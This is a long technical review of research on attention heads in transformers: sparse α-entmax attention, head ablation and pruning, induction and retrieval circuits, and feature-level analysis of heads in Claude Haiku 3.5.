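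The heads also add only a small signal that depends on the first piece, and the feed-forward network that follows combines it with the second piece. Correia and colleagues had supposed, without testing it, that their head provided "a useful service to the higher layers" by combining the pieces. The Llama 2 results make this more plausible, though Llama 2 is a softmax decoder, in which a piece can attend only to earlier pieces, while the 2019 head belongs to an encoder, in which a piece can attend in both directions.

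### A readable head with almost no zeros

Another head in the first encoder layer learned an α of 1.05, close to softmax. When the current token is a question word such as "what", this head puts nearly all its weight on the question mark at the end of the sentence. This could help with translating into German, where a question and a subordinate clause beginning with "what" differ in word order.

Correia and colleagues illustrate the head with two sentences. In "However, what is Armani Polo?", the head at "what" attends to the question mark. In "You wonder what more people expect", which ends with a full stop, it doesn't give the last token a high weight. This comparison helps distinguish the head from one that always attends to the end of the sentence, which would do just as well on questions. But it is only one example, and the percentages in the table cover only sentences with question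 marks.

All three models had a head like this, and more zeros didn't make it clearer. The 1.5-entmax version had the lowest average, 97.0%, compared with 98.5% for softmax. The adaptive version had the highest, 99.5%, but sparsity can hardly explain its one-point lead over softmax. At the head's α of 1.05, a token's score has to exceed every other by 20 before the token takes all the weight, and the head's attention map is visibly dense.

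A person can read these rows easily, because 99.5% of the weight on one token is as clear as 100%. Rows for other tokens are less tidy. Correia and colleagues suggest that the low α helps the head pick out "Armani Polo" as a single phrase, which requires spreading its weight over several pieces. The name "question-mark head" therefore mostly describes what the head does at question words, which make up a small part of most texts.

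### A head that becomes less certain

A head's α stays fixed after training, but the number of tokens it gives nonzero weight can still change from one sentence to the next. Correia and colleagues thought this variation could help a reader find where a head's attention is uncertain.

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* gives the example of a head with α at 1.33, whose attention map is sparser for "Which symptoms indicate a sexually transmitted disease?" than for "Here, this layer is thin". It interprets the sparser map as greater confidence in handling the long phrase "a sexually transmitted disease", and suggests looking for ambiguity where a usually sparse head spreads its attention more widely.

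The mechanism makes sense because more tokens keep non-zero weights when their scores are close together. Counting those weights is a simple way to find cases where the scores are close, while a reader of softmax maps would need another measure of spread.

But a wide support doesn't have to mean uncertainty. The bracket-counting head that Gao and colleagues found attends to the whole context because it computes an average. Correia and colleagues didn't check their interpretation against a separate measure of ambiguity, such as how often people disagree about a phrase or how often the model mistranslates it. Their evidence is two sentences, so the idea is a suggestion for further work.

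### How much the comparison can support

The three English-to-German models differ in their attention function, but they also came from separate training runs, which can differ by chance. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) compared two softmax news-summarisation models that were identical except for their random starting values. Both had a similar number of positional heads, but only one had a head that concentrated on place names.

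A fourth previous-token head in the adaptive model, or a point or two of extra confidence, could therefore be due to chance in training. The subword result is harder to explain by chance, since the gap is larger and both sparse models had two heads that scored higher than any head in the softmax model. Training each version several times would have shown how much of the difference comes from α.

Baan and colleagues also tried sparsemax on summarization, and their results provide some independent evidence that sparsity makes heads more specialized. In the encoder, 97% of the attention weights could be zero without hurting the summaries. When they used sparsemax everywhere except the top decoder layer, heads concentrated more strongly on particular parts of speech and on names. They also found a head for determiners or pronouns that they hadn't seen in the softmax models.

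Sparsity may also help researchers decide which heads to examine. A transformer with 144 heads produces too many attention maps to read comfortably, and the learned α gives each head a single number to sort by. Correia and colleagues say that sparsity made it easy to identify heads worth analysing, and their subword-merging head does have a high α. However, sorting by α alone would have put the question-mark head near the bottom. A head with a low α tends to spread its weight, but it can still follow a simple rule in some rows of its map.

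The researchers also didn't test whether other people find the sparse maps easier to read. They could have shown readers unlabelled maps from the softmax and adaptive models and compared how quickly and accurately the readers identified each head's role. The only evidence that the sparse maps are easier to read is the measurements in the table and the researchers' own experience of finding the heads.

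They also did not remove any heads to see whether the translations changed, which fits their stated focus on "a more mechanical aspect of interpretation". One could test whether the question-mark head affects the German word order, for example, by replacing its output with an average value and checking whether questions come out as statements.

Baan and colleagues ran ablations of this kind, with mixed results. When they switched off heads one at a time in the softmax summariser, only a head trained specifically to copy words from the article made a statistically significant difference to how well the summaries matched human ones. In the sparsemax model, nine heads made a significant difference, which suggests that individual sparse heads contribute more. But when they trained the models to switch off as many heads as possible, the sparsemax model could do without 43 of its 64 heads, compared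 with 34 for the softmax model. A clear role was a poor guide to whether the summariser needed a head, since many of the heads switched off in the sparsemax model had clear grammatical roles, while one that it kept attended almost entirely to the word "the".

Correia and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the regular roles of positional heads could inspire attention patterns fixed in advance. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, built translation models this way, replacing all but one head in each encoder layer with fixed patterns based only on position. Translation quality held up, and with little training data BLEU rose by as much as 3 points.

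A short description of where these heads attend was thus precise enough to build working replacements. Raganato and colleagues trained their models with the fixed patterns from the start, so the remaining parts could adapt to them. Overwriting the positional heads of a finished model, such as the one from 2019, could do more damage because the other parts would not have adapted to the change.

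## How is sparsity spread across layers and heads?

The heads described so far stood out because they did something recognisable, but they are a small part of a model with 144 heads. Correia and colleagues also collected statistics on the other heads of their English-to-German model. Sparsity varied widely between heads, and some had hardly any zeros after training. Later models also mix sparse and dense heads, though not in the same layers.

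### How α changes during training

Each head's α started at a random value. In the heads that Correia and colleagues tracked, α usually fell at first, so the heads became denser. After about a thousand training steps, α changed direction in some heads. In head 8 of the second encoder layer, it fell to about 1.3 before climbing to nearly 2, which made the head one of the sparsest in the model. The starting value evidently didn't determine how sparse a head became.

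Their explanation is that spreading attention helps while the model is still uncertain, and that heads can narrow their focus once they specialise. Another possible reason is that α-entmax gives zero gradient to a token with zero weight, so training doesn't directly teach a head to attend to a useful token it ignores. A dense head receives some gradient from every token.

Vasylenko and colleagues saw this problem in an extreme form. They trained small models with fixed α to find the largest item in a list of 16, then tested them on lists of 4,096. Accuracy rose from 36.8% at α = 1.5 to 53.4% at α = 16, because the task needs very concentrated attention. At α = 64 it fell to 28.1%. They attribute the drop to rows in which one token takes all the weight, which leaves the head with no gradient to learn from.

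### Two groups in the encoder

By the end of training, the encoder's values of α had separated into two groups, one near 2 and the other between 1 (softmax) and 1.5. The decoder's self-attention and the cross-attention each had a single group.

A head's density is lower when it produces more zeros. With α fixed at 1.5, heads tended to be sparse, with similar densities in all three types of attention. With learned α, the heads with low α produced many fully dense rows. Apart from these rows, encoder heads tended to be extremely sparse, while densities in the other two types of attention were more evenly spread.

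A head with a low α is almost always fully dense. In a row of 20 tokens, a head with an α of 1.05 gives some weight to every token whose score is within about 17 of the highest. At α = 1.5, a token is certain to get weight only if its score is within about 0.45 of the highest.

Correia and colleagues conclude that "perhaps entirely sparse Transformers are suboptimal", and the density figures give this some support. Heads with α fixed at 1.5 could have become dense by shrinking their attention scores, but mostly didn't, so letting α vary changed what training produced. The translation scores are less clear evidence, since learned α beat the fixed value on only two of the four datasets.

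### Why encoder and decoder densities are hard to compare

Correia and colleagues suggest that decoder self-attention is denser because each position can attend only to the tokens written so far. With so few tokens available, giving many of them zero weight might lose too much information.

Part of the difference could also arise because a decoder head can attend to fewer tokens at early positions. The first position can attend only to itself, so its density is always 1. The density is at least 1/2 at the second position, at least 1/3 at the third, and so on. Over a 20-token sentence, a decoder head that attends to exactly one token per row has an average density of 18%. An encoder head that does the same has a density of 5%, because every row has 20 visible tokens.

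Neither explanation works for cross-attention, where every position can attend to the whole source sentence. Cross-attention also lacked the encoder's cluster of very sparse heads, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Differences between layers and within them

Correia and colleagues report in one sentence that heads in the last layers were denser on average than heads in the first ones, but they don't give the averages. They compare this with a finding by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose language models learned how far back each head could attend. In those models, lower layers learned shorter spans than higher ones. Both results would make sense if early layers mostly combined neighbouring tokens and later layers drew on more of the text.

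However, heads within a layer can differ greatly in sparsity, which the average does not show. The first encoder layer contains both the question-mark head, with an α of 1.05, and the subword-merging head, with an α of 1.91. Learning α also produced a wider range of densities than fixing it at 1.5. A head's layer is therefore a poor guide to its sparsity. The appendix plots the same statistics for the other three language pairs, but the paper discusses only English to German.

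### Do sparse heads play more varied roles?

Correia and colleagues also measured how much the heads in a layer disagree about where to attend, using a form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For *h* heads whose weights in a given row are *p*₁ to *p*ₕ, it is

JS = S((*p*₁ + … + *p*ₕ)/*h*) − (S(*p*₁) + … + S(*p*ₕ))/*h*,

where S is the Shannon entropy. The first term is the entropy of the heads' average row, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. If all the heads have identical weights, the two terms are equal and the divergence is zero. If each head concentrates on a different token, the average row is much more spread out than any single head's row, and the divergence is large. They scaled the result so that it cannot exceed 1, and averaged it over all the validation sentences.

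Both sparse models scored higher than the softmax model. In the encoder and cross-attention, the scores peaked in the middle layers. Correia and colleagues interpret a higher score as a sign that heads take on more varied roles.

A small example gives a reason to doubt that interpretation. Suppose two heads attend to the same two tokens, one with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other with 0.4 and 0.6. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each head's own entropy is about 0.97 bits, so the divergence is about 0.03 bits. If the weights sharpen to (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is still an even split, but each head's own entropy falls to zero, so the divergence rises to 1 bit. That is more than a thirtyfold increase, although each head still gives more weight to the same token as before.

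Replacing softmax with sparsemax can increase the divergence between two heads without changing their scores. If the heads favour different tokens of a pair, and each scores its favoured token 1 point above the other, softmax gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and a divergence of 0.16, while sparsemax gives weights of 1 and 0 and a divergence of 1.

Sharper weights don't always increase the divergence between heads. Two heads with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) have a divergence of about 0.09. Sharpening both to (1, 0) reduces it to zero, because both heads favour the same token. The higher scores of the sparse models therefore suggest that their heads often favour different tokens. But softmax heads might do so just as often, with weights so even that the divergence stays low.

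A fairer comparison would count how often two heads give their largest weight to different tokens, since that count doesn't depend on how sharp the weights are. Sharpness also makes the peak in the middle layers hard to interpret, since heads there could have more varied roles or just sharper weights.

### A model that processes images and text

Bhargava (2020), in *Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations*, applied learned α to LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about pictures. LXMERT has nine layers that process the question, five that process objects in the picture, and five that combine the two. It answered 71.7% of test questions correctly with learned α and 72.4% with softmax.

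Heads that processed language became mostly sparse in the intermediate layers. For visual input, α stayed below 1.5, and some heads that started out sparse became denser during training. Attention was denser still where the model combined the two kinds of input. This fits the earlier finding that training settles on a mixture, but the pattern across layers differs. The type of input seems to matter more than depth. Bhargava suggests that the model treats pictures as more complex than text, but the experiment didn't test this. The published plots cover only six of the twelve heads in each layer, partway through training.

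The values of α may also be low simply because LXMERT had already been trained with softmax, and staying close to softmax would disturb it least. When Gonçalves and colleagues later switched a trained one-billion-parameter language model abruptly from softmax to 1.5-entmax, its average score on short-text tests fell from 53.0% to 42.2%. Training on two billion more tokens brought it back to 53.0%. A model trained with α-entmax from the start might settle on quite different values of α.

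### How attention spreads out in longer texts

The translation models processed single sentences, but current language models process thousands of tokens, and length by itself changes how attention is distributed. Vasylenko and colleagues measure how evenly attention is spread by dividing the entropy of a row by log *n*, the highest entropy possible with *n* tokens. A result of 1 means the weights are perfectly even.

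Under softmax, this ratio approaches 1 as the text gets longer, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. Vasylenko and colleagues call this dispersion. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most *R*, no weight can exceed *e*^*R*/*n*, so the entropy is at least log *n* − *R*. As *n* grows, *R* becomes negligible next to log *n*. In the earlier example, where one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, the ratio is 0.93 at a thousand tokens and almost exactly 1 at a million.

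An α-entmax head can avoid spreading its attention almost evenly over a long input, because its entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens in its support (those given nonzero weight). If the support grows only as fast as the square root of the input length *n*, for example, the ratio of entropy to log *n* ends up no higher than one half as *n* grows. Whether the support stays small depends on the scores, since equal scores still produce an even spread.

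The length of a row can affect a head's density. Suppose a head's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and α is 1.5. In a row of a thousand tokens, about 49 (5%) get nonzero weight. In a row of a million, about 4,900 (0.5%) do. The head looks ten times sparser even though neither α nor the range of its scores has changed, so densities measured on 20-token sentences can't be compared directly with densities measured on long documents.

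### Different heads need different scaling

How fast the support should grow depends on what the head has to do. Vasylenko and colleagues trained small models on texts of at most 64 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. In one task, the model had to recall the values paired with given keys. At about 65,000 tokens, softmax got 3.0% of the answers right and α-entmax with fixed scaling got 9.3%. Their adaptive version, in which each head learns how to scale its scores with length, got 95.3%. At 16,000 tokens, α-entmax with fixed scaling got 66.8% and softmax got 80.2%, so setting some attention weights to zero wasn't enough by itself to beat softmax.

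Copying a text and finding the largest item in a list required opposite adjustments to the multiplier. On texts of 1,024 tokens, α-entmax with fixed scaling copied 0.2% correctly, compared with 99.4% for the adaptive version. Every head in the adaptive model learned to shrink its multiplier as the text got longer, which spreads attention more widely. For finding the largest item, the best version used a multiplier that grew with length, which sharpens attention.

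Vasylenko and colleagues saw heads develop different scaling in a small language model with 12 layers and about 120 million parameters. Each head learned a separate multiplier for each of 1,024 positions, so no formula constrained how its scaling changed with length.

They tested how well simple formulas fit the resulting curves, using *R*², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than predicting the average. Their own formula, δ + β(log *n*)^γ, reached 0.17. A straight line reached 0.12, and the formula without the exponent γ scored −14, far worse than predicting the average. The exponent clearly helps, but even the best formula leaves most of the variation unexplained. The experiment supports the claim that heads need different scaling more strongly than the claim that this formula describes how they differ.

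### Sparsity in a one-billion-parameter model

*AdaSplash-2* measures sparsity by layer and head in a much larger language model. With α fixed at 1.5, differences in sparsity come from the scores and from how the heads take word order into account. Each layer has 24 heads. Half use ALiBi, which lowers each token's score in proportion to its distance. The other half have no positional encoding.

With α-entmax, the ALiBi penalty creates a hard cutoff. Suppose a head's scores range from 0 to 10 before a penalty of 0.5 per position. A token 24 positions back loses 12 points, so even if it started at 10 and the current token at 0, it ends up 2 points behind. At α = 1.5, that gap is enough to give it zero weight. The head therefore can't attend to any token 24 or more positions back, however relevant, and its sparsity on a long text comes largely from the penalty the designers chose.

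Gonçalves and colleagues averaged their measurements over 64 texts at each of several lengths, from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The ALiBi heads were sparse in every layer at every length. The heads without positional encoding were fairly dense at 4,000 tokens and became sparser as the texts got longer, most noticeably in the middle and later layers. But in the 2019 translation model, the later layers were denser than the earlier ones.

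The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Gonçalves and colleagues counted empty 64-by-64 blocks of the attention map, not single weights, so their result depends on where the non-zero weights fall as well as how many there are.

If each of the last 64 rows of a 4,096-token text puts all its weight on one token chosen at random, the density is about 0.02%, yet only about 37% of the blocks are empty. A previous-token head has the same density but leaves nearly all of the blocks empty, because its weights lie next to one another. When the random head processes a 32,768-token text, 88% of the blocks are empty, though it still attends to one token per row. Some of the increase in sparsity with length may therefore come from measuring sparsity by blocks. Heads that looked dense at 4,000 tokens may have been attending to a few scattered tokens.

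The choice of layer also affects the speed figures. Gonçalves and colleagues tested how training time changes with text length using sparsity levels from a single layer, chosen because it was very sparse. A whole model also has denser layers, where the program can skip less.

Duarte and colleagues give a rough upper limit on density by token for a one-billion-parameter model from the same work. Their method kept nearly all of the support while reading 36.5% of the stored tokens at a length of 16,000 and 26.9% at 32,000. The support therefore averaged at most about a third of the text, and probably less, because the method reads whole pages of tokens to catch the few that matter. They don't report figures for each layer.

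The only other evidence on how sparsity varies with depth comes from an eight-layer model that Vasylenko and colleagues trained to copy texts of 256 tokens. Its first layer had fewer than five active tokens on average. This agrees with the translation model, where early layers were sparser, but copying is a narrow task that may require the first layer to attend to very few tokens.

### Comparing α-entmax with softmax

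Density can't show how concentrated softmax attention is, because it is always 1. A measure that works for both functions is the share of a head's weight that falls on a limited number of tokens. Duarte and colleagues selected pages of tokens in the same way for a softmax model and an α-entmax model, and recorded how much weight fell outside the selection. At a length of 16,000 tokens, the averages were:

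| Share of tokens read | Weight missed, α-entmax | Weight missed, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.4% | 24.3% |
| 25% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

Attention was somewhat more concentrated in the α-entmax model, but the missed weight varied widely. When this model read 10% of the tokens, the standard deviation of the missed weight was 18.7 percentage points, larger than the average. The selection missed almost none of the weight in some cases and a large part of it in others.

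Other measurements make softmax look far more concentrated. In the first *AdaSplash* paper, Gonçalves and colleagues cite evidence that in Llama 3 8B, on texts of 128,000 tokens, about 3% of the attention weights hold more than 96% of the total. That figure counts the largest weights individually, whereas Duarte and colleagues chose whole pages using short summaries of their contents, so their 10% included many tokens with little weight and missed some with a lot. The models and text lengths also differed. Concentrated weight may not fall on relevant words, since softmax heads often give much of their weight to an attention sink, a token that receives high weight whatever its content.

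Neither set of softmax figures is broken down by layer, so we can't tell from them whether softmax attention becomes more or less concentrated with depth. To find out, researchers would need to train softmax and α-entmax versions of the same model and measure, for each layer, the smallest share of tokens that holds, say, 95% of the weight. They would need to use texts of the same length and report heads with and without a built-in distance penalty separately.

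## Do head roles hold up when they are tested?

A head role such as "attends to the previous token" can describe an attention map accurately and still mislead if the model hardly depends on the head, or if the head does other things on text that nobody examined. Researchers have tested for both problems mostly in ordinary softmax transformers, by removing heads to see how the model's performance changes and by studying individual heads across a wide range of text.

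### Removing most of an encoder's heads

Voita and colleagues trained softmax models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and studied the 48 heads in each encoder. They found positional heads, heads that follow grammatical relations, and a head that attends to rare words.

For each grammatical relation, one study counted how often a head gave its largest weight to the word chosen by an automatic parser, and compared this with a rule that always picks the most common relative position. In an English-to-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object matched the parser 78% of the time, against 41% for the rule. The best head for finding a noun's adjective scored 74%, against 72% for the rule. From the attention maps alone, both could look like grammar heads, but the second may do little more than attend to a fixed position.

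The rare-word head was in the first layer of every model. In a model trained on film subtitles, it gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences containing a fairly uncommon token. Voita and colleagues estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction's score backwards through the network and divides it among the components. This head was by far the most important in its layer, yet its largest weights were low on average, so a reader who sorted heads by how concentrated their attention was would have missed it.

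To find out which heads the encoder could lose, they multiplied the output of each head *i* by a gate *g*ᵢ, which had the same value for every sentence. They then continued training the finished model to minimise

translation loss + λ Σ (1 − P(*g*ᵢ = 0)).

The sum is the expected number of heads still switched on, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A plain count of open gates provides no gradient for training, so the gates are random during training and the model learns how likely each is to be zero. By the end of training, almost every gate was either nearly always open or nearly always closed.

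On WMT, a standard collection of translated text, the encoder lost only 0.15 BLEU points when 38 of its 48 heads were removed. On subtitles, where sentences are shorter, it needed only four heads to stay within 0.25 points of the full model. Both losses are smaller than the 0.27-point difference from which Kocmi and colleagues could not tell which system people preferred. Heads with positional and grammatical roles were removed last, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had every role the researchers had identified.

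The encoder kept training while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could take over work from the missing ones. Some did, with positional heads beginning to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a translation encoder needs these roles than that it needs the particular heads that first had them. Extra heads also seem to help a model learn, even if it can do without most of them later. When Voita and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only 26 heads across its encoder and decoder, it scored 28.41 BLEU. A model pruned down to the same 26 heads scored 28.90, and the full model with 144 heads scored 29.6.

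Paul Michel and colleagues also studied head removal in 2019, but they set the output of finished heads to zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, report that most of the 144 heads in BERT, a widely used language encoder, contributed little when Michel and colleagues tested them one at a time. The heads with the largest attention weights weren't always the ones that mattered most. (The review also lists positional heads among the least important in Voita and colleagues' work, but the original paper found the opposite.)

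*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses a mathematical model that suggests one reason for the surplus. In the model, small attention layers learn to find a token that carries one of several hidden features. They need only about one head per feature, so about five heads can be removed from a layer with eight heads and three features. A softmax head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, which makes its attention map noisy. An α-entmax head must also put its weight somewhere, but it could put all of it on one irrelevant token and look as if it had a clear role.

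### Heads that depend on other heads

Some roles, such as induction, need more than one head. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later. An induction head at the second "Harry" attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made this role widely known, and the induction head has become the standard example of a head with a clear job.

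To find "Potter", the induction head needs information about the word before it. In the simplest version, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from the first "Potter" to the first "Harry" and adds "the token before this one was Harry" to the vector at "Potter". The induction head's query at the second "Harry" then matches that added information. The induction head's attention map shows the weight on "Potter" but not the earlier head's contribution to it. Removing either head would break the behaviour.

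The best-known larger example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Tan, Chen and colleagues call the circuit the canonical worked example of head-level circuit discovery in *HydraHead* (2026).

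When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from this circuit, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the right name. Because these backup heads compensate, ablation makes the name movers look less important than they are in the intact model. Removing a backup head alone also changes little, although the model depends on it once the name movers are gone.

### Removing heads from large language models

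Removing any 25 heads might do some damage, so a large drop in performance after ablation doesn't confirm a role on its own. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares heads with a suspected role against randomly chosen heads.

They started with retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text. They hid a sentence in the text and asked the model a question about it. A head earned a point each time the model produced a word from the hidden sentence while the head's largest attention weight was on that word. A head's retrieval score is its points divided by the length of the hidden sentence. A head needed a score of only 0.01 to count as a retrieval head, and 183 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B passed.

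Patel and colleagues then put the hidden sentence in one language and asked for the answer in another. A head scored when its largest attention weight was on the word whose translation the model was producing. They call the heads that passed this test retrieval-transition heads. In another model, Qwen2.5 7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads were also among the top 15 retrieval heads for English.

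To test the roles, they masked the 25 highest-scoring heads of each type, or 25 random heads, and gave the models tasks in which the question and answer were in the same language:

| Model and task | No heads masked | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths problems | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading questions | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
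| Qwen2.5 7B, maths problems | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading questions | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |

The maths figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over four languages. The reading figures are F1 scores, averaged over three languages. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

Patel and colleagues describe the effect of random masking as negligible on average, but it lowered Llama's score on the maths problems by 8.7 points, mostly because its score in Swahili fell from 48.0% to 27.2%. Masking the retrieval heads lowered the score by 21.8 points compared with the intact model, but by 13.1 points compared with random masking. Using random masking as the baseline hardly changes the result for retrieval-transition heads, whose removal left Llama almost unable to solve the problems.

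What these heads do is less certain. The researchers interpret them as turning the model's internal concepts into words of the target language, but masking them also reduced Llama's score on English maths problems, which needed no translation, from 73.2% to 3.6%. The researchers also examined German exam questions that Qwen answered correctly when intact but got wrong both with retrieval-transition heads masked and with retrieval heads masked. In the first case 64% of the wrong answers were incoherent or repetitive, compared with 13% in the second. Another language model sorted these failures, and it agreed with a human on 78% of a sample of 50. The heads clearly matter, but a model that can no longer write coherently will fail at almost anything, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of their particular job.

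Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, checked for such general damage by testing other abilities. They looked for the five heads that matter most for a task. Removing each head in turn from Llama 3.1 8B takes 1,024 runs of the test, so they switched off random groups of heads and recorded the model's accuracy each time. They then used a regression to estimate how much each head contributed, assuming that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. This method took as few as 100 runs.

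Setting the output of five heads to zero reduced Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 60.5 percentage points, while its average on four general tests fell by only 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the losses were 40.6 and 1.0 points. Zeroing the heads that the researchers found with GSM8K also lowered Llama's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points.

Two of Llama's heads together accounted for a loss of 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The evidence for a role is much stronger here, because the attention maps suggest a task, and removing the heads impairs that task while leaving most other abilities intact. But the model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task heads and removed most of the others, so these heads can't do arithmetic alone.

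The separation between tasks looks clean partly because the researchers excluded "universal heads", which the method also returned, from the task results. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the model's score by 81.3 points on maths and 63.4 on code. The model then often repeated one sentence from its working, or gave the same function for checking prime numbers whatever program it was asked to write. Another universal head attended overwhelmingly to the token that marks the start of the text, so it may help to create an attention sink. These heads may matter a great deal without having any role that a person would recognise from the task.

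### What ablation can miss

Ablation understates a head's importance when backup heads compensate for its removal or when another head duplicates it. If two heads supply the same information, removing both may be disastrous even though removing either one alone changes nothing. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance then depends on which other heads are present. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work that learned gates over heads and similarly found that their effects depend on context. Bair and colleagues' regression treats these interactions between heads as noise.

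Ablation can also overstate a head's importance. Later layers were trained with the head's usual output, and replacing that output with zeros may give them an input unlike any in training. Some of the damage then comes from the unfamiliar input. Using the head's average output instead reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the average may also be a vector that never occurs on real text.

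Tan, Chen and colleagues use a method that avoids zeros and limits compensation by other heads. They take a prompt *x* and make a copy *x*′ in which a different number is the right answer. They run the model on *x*, but replace one head's output with its output from *x*′. To measure the effect, they use *m*, the gap between the model's raw score for the original answer and its score for the alternative. The head's importance is

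[*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* with the head replaced)] / [*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′)].

Suppose the gap is 6 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one. If replacing a head lowers the gap from 6 to 3, the head's importance is 3/10, or 0.3. During this test the researchers hold the outputs of all later attention heads at their original values, so none of them can act as a backup.

This makes a head that works only by supplying information to later heads appear to do nothing. Induction depends on such a head, the previous-token head, which never writes the answer itself. The researchers look for these heads in a second step, called path patching, which changes only what one head sends to another. On the task of finding facts in long texts, they identified almost all the important heads after about two rounds of tracing backwards.

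They used the scores to choose which quarter of the heads in Qwen3-1.7B would keep full attention. The rest were given linear attention, which needs less computation because it compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. After retraining, the model that kept full attention in the highest-scoring heads found 98.7% of single facts hidden in texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A version that kept it in the last quarter of the heads in every layer, whatever their scores, found 85.6%. On texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, the two models found 81.7% and 62.6%. The scores evidently identify heads that are useful for retrieval. However, they measure only how much a chosen task depends on a head, and a head that is necessary for that task can do something quite different on other text.

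### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining a head across a broad sample of text, to see what it does outside the task it is known for. They work at Anthropic, and their case studies come from its model Claude Haiku 3.5.

HeadVis shows attention maps and also breaks a head's computation into features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that tends to represent something recognisable, such as "the current token is a new line". A separate network, trained on the model's activity, finds these directions. HeadVis shows which pairs of query and key features produced a high attention score, and which features the head copied from the tokens it attended to.

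**A head that matches rhymes.** The first head performs induction, but the words it matches aren't always identical. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hadn't appeared earlier. The main query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. After matching the sounds, the head copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

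Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, or related words such as "aunt" and "uncle". The usual test for induction heads measures how much weight a head gives to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. It misses these looser matches because it counts only identical tokens. The test can therefore make a head's role look narrower than it is, or miss the role altogether.

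**A head with three roles.** A study of how the model determines when to start a new line had already described the second head. It attends from one line break to the previous one and helps to compute the width of the line. On a broader sample of text, it also joins the pieces of split words, like the subword-merging head in the 2019 translation model. In "interpretability", for example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret". Its third role is to connect the parts of a year. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

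These could have been three examples of one general behaviour, such as attending to the start of a unit. To check, the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. Each plot had separate clusters for line breaks, words and years, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours. They regard the plots as a source of hypotheses, since vectors can separate in ways that don't affect the attention score. A stronger test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original.

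Even the rule for years was wrong in one detail. The attention maps and feature scores both suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They found this cutoff by testing every year, but they don't explain it. Even a large number of typical examples would probably not have revealed it.

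Earlier work had found a head that attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but the head also does other things. In the broad sample, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The plots that had separated the previous head's jobs showed one continuous cloud for this head, and the attention maps gave only a vague idea of what it was doing.

The features were more informative. In multiple-choice questions, a query feature for being about to give an answer matches a key feature for "correct answer". Other query and key features match in the same way in a sentiment task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seems to find content the model has marked as relevant and copy it.

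The researchers then checked what the head's key matrix does to these features. In the model's ordinary vectors, "correct answer" and other features for relevant content point in almost unrelated directions. The key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them alike. The same test on the line-width head's year features found only other features about years. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they examined only a handful of examples. They also can't describe the job precisely enough to predict what the head will do on new text, which makes the guess hard to refute.

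The fourth head mostly attends between places, people and teams. At first it seemed to link related names, but it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" and not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. The researchers suspected that the head attends less between names in the same group. They tested this on 185 sentences that said five cities were in the same country when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

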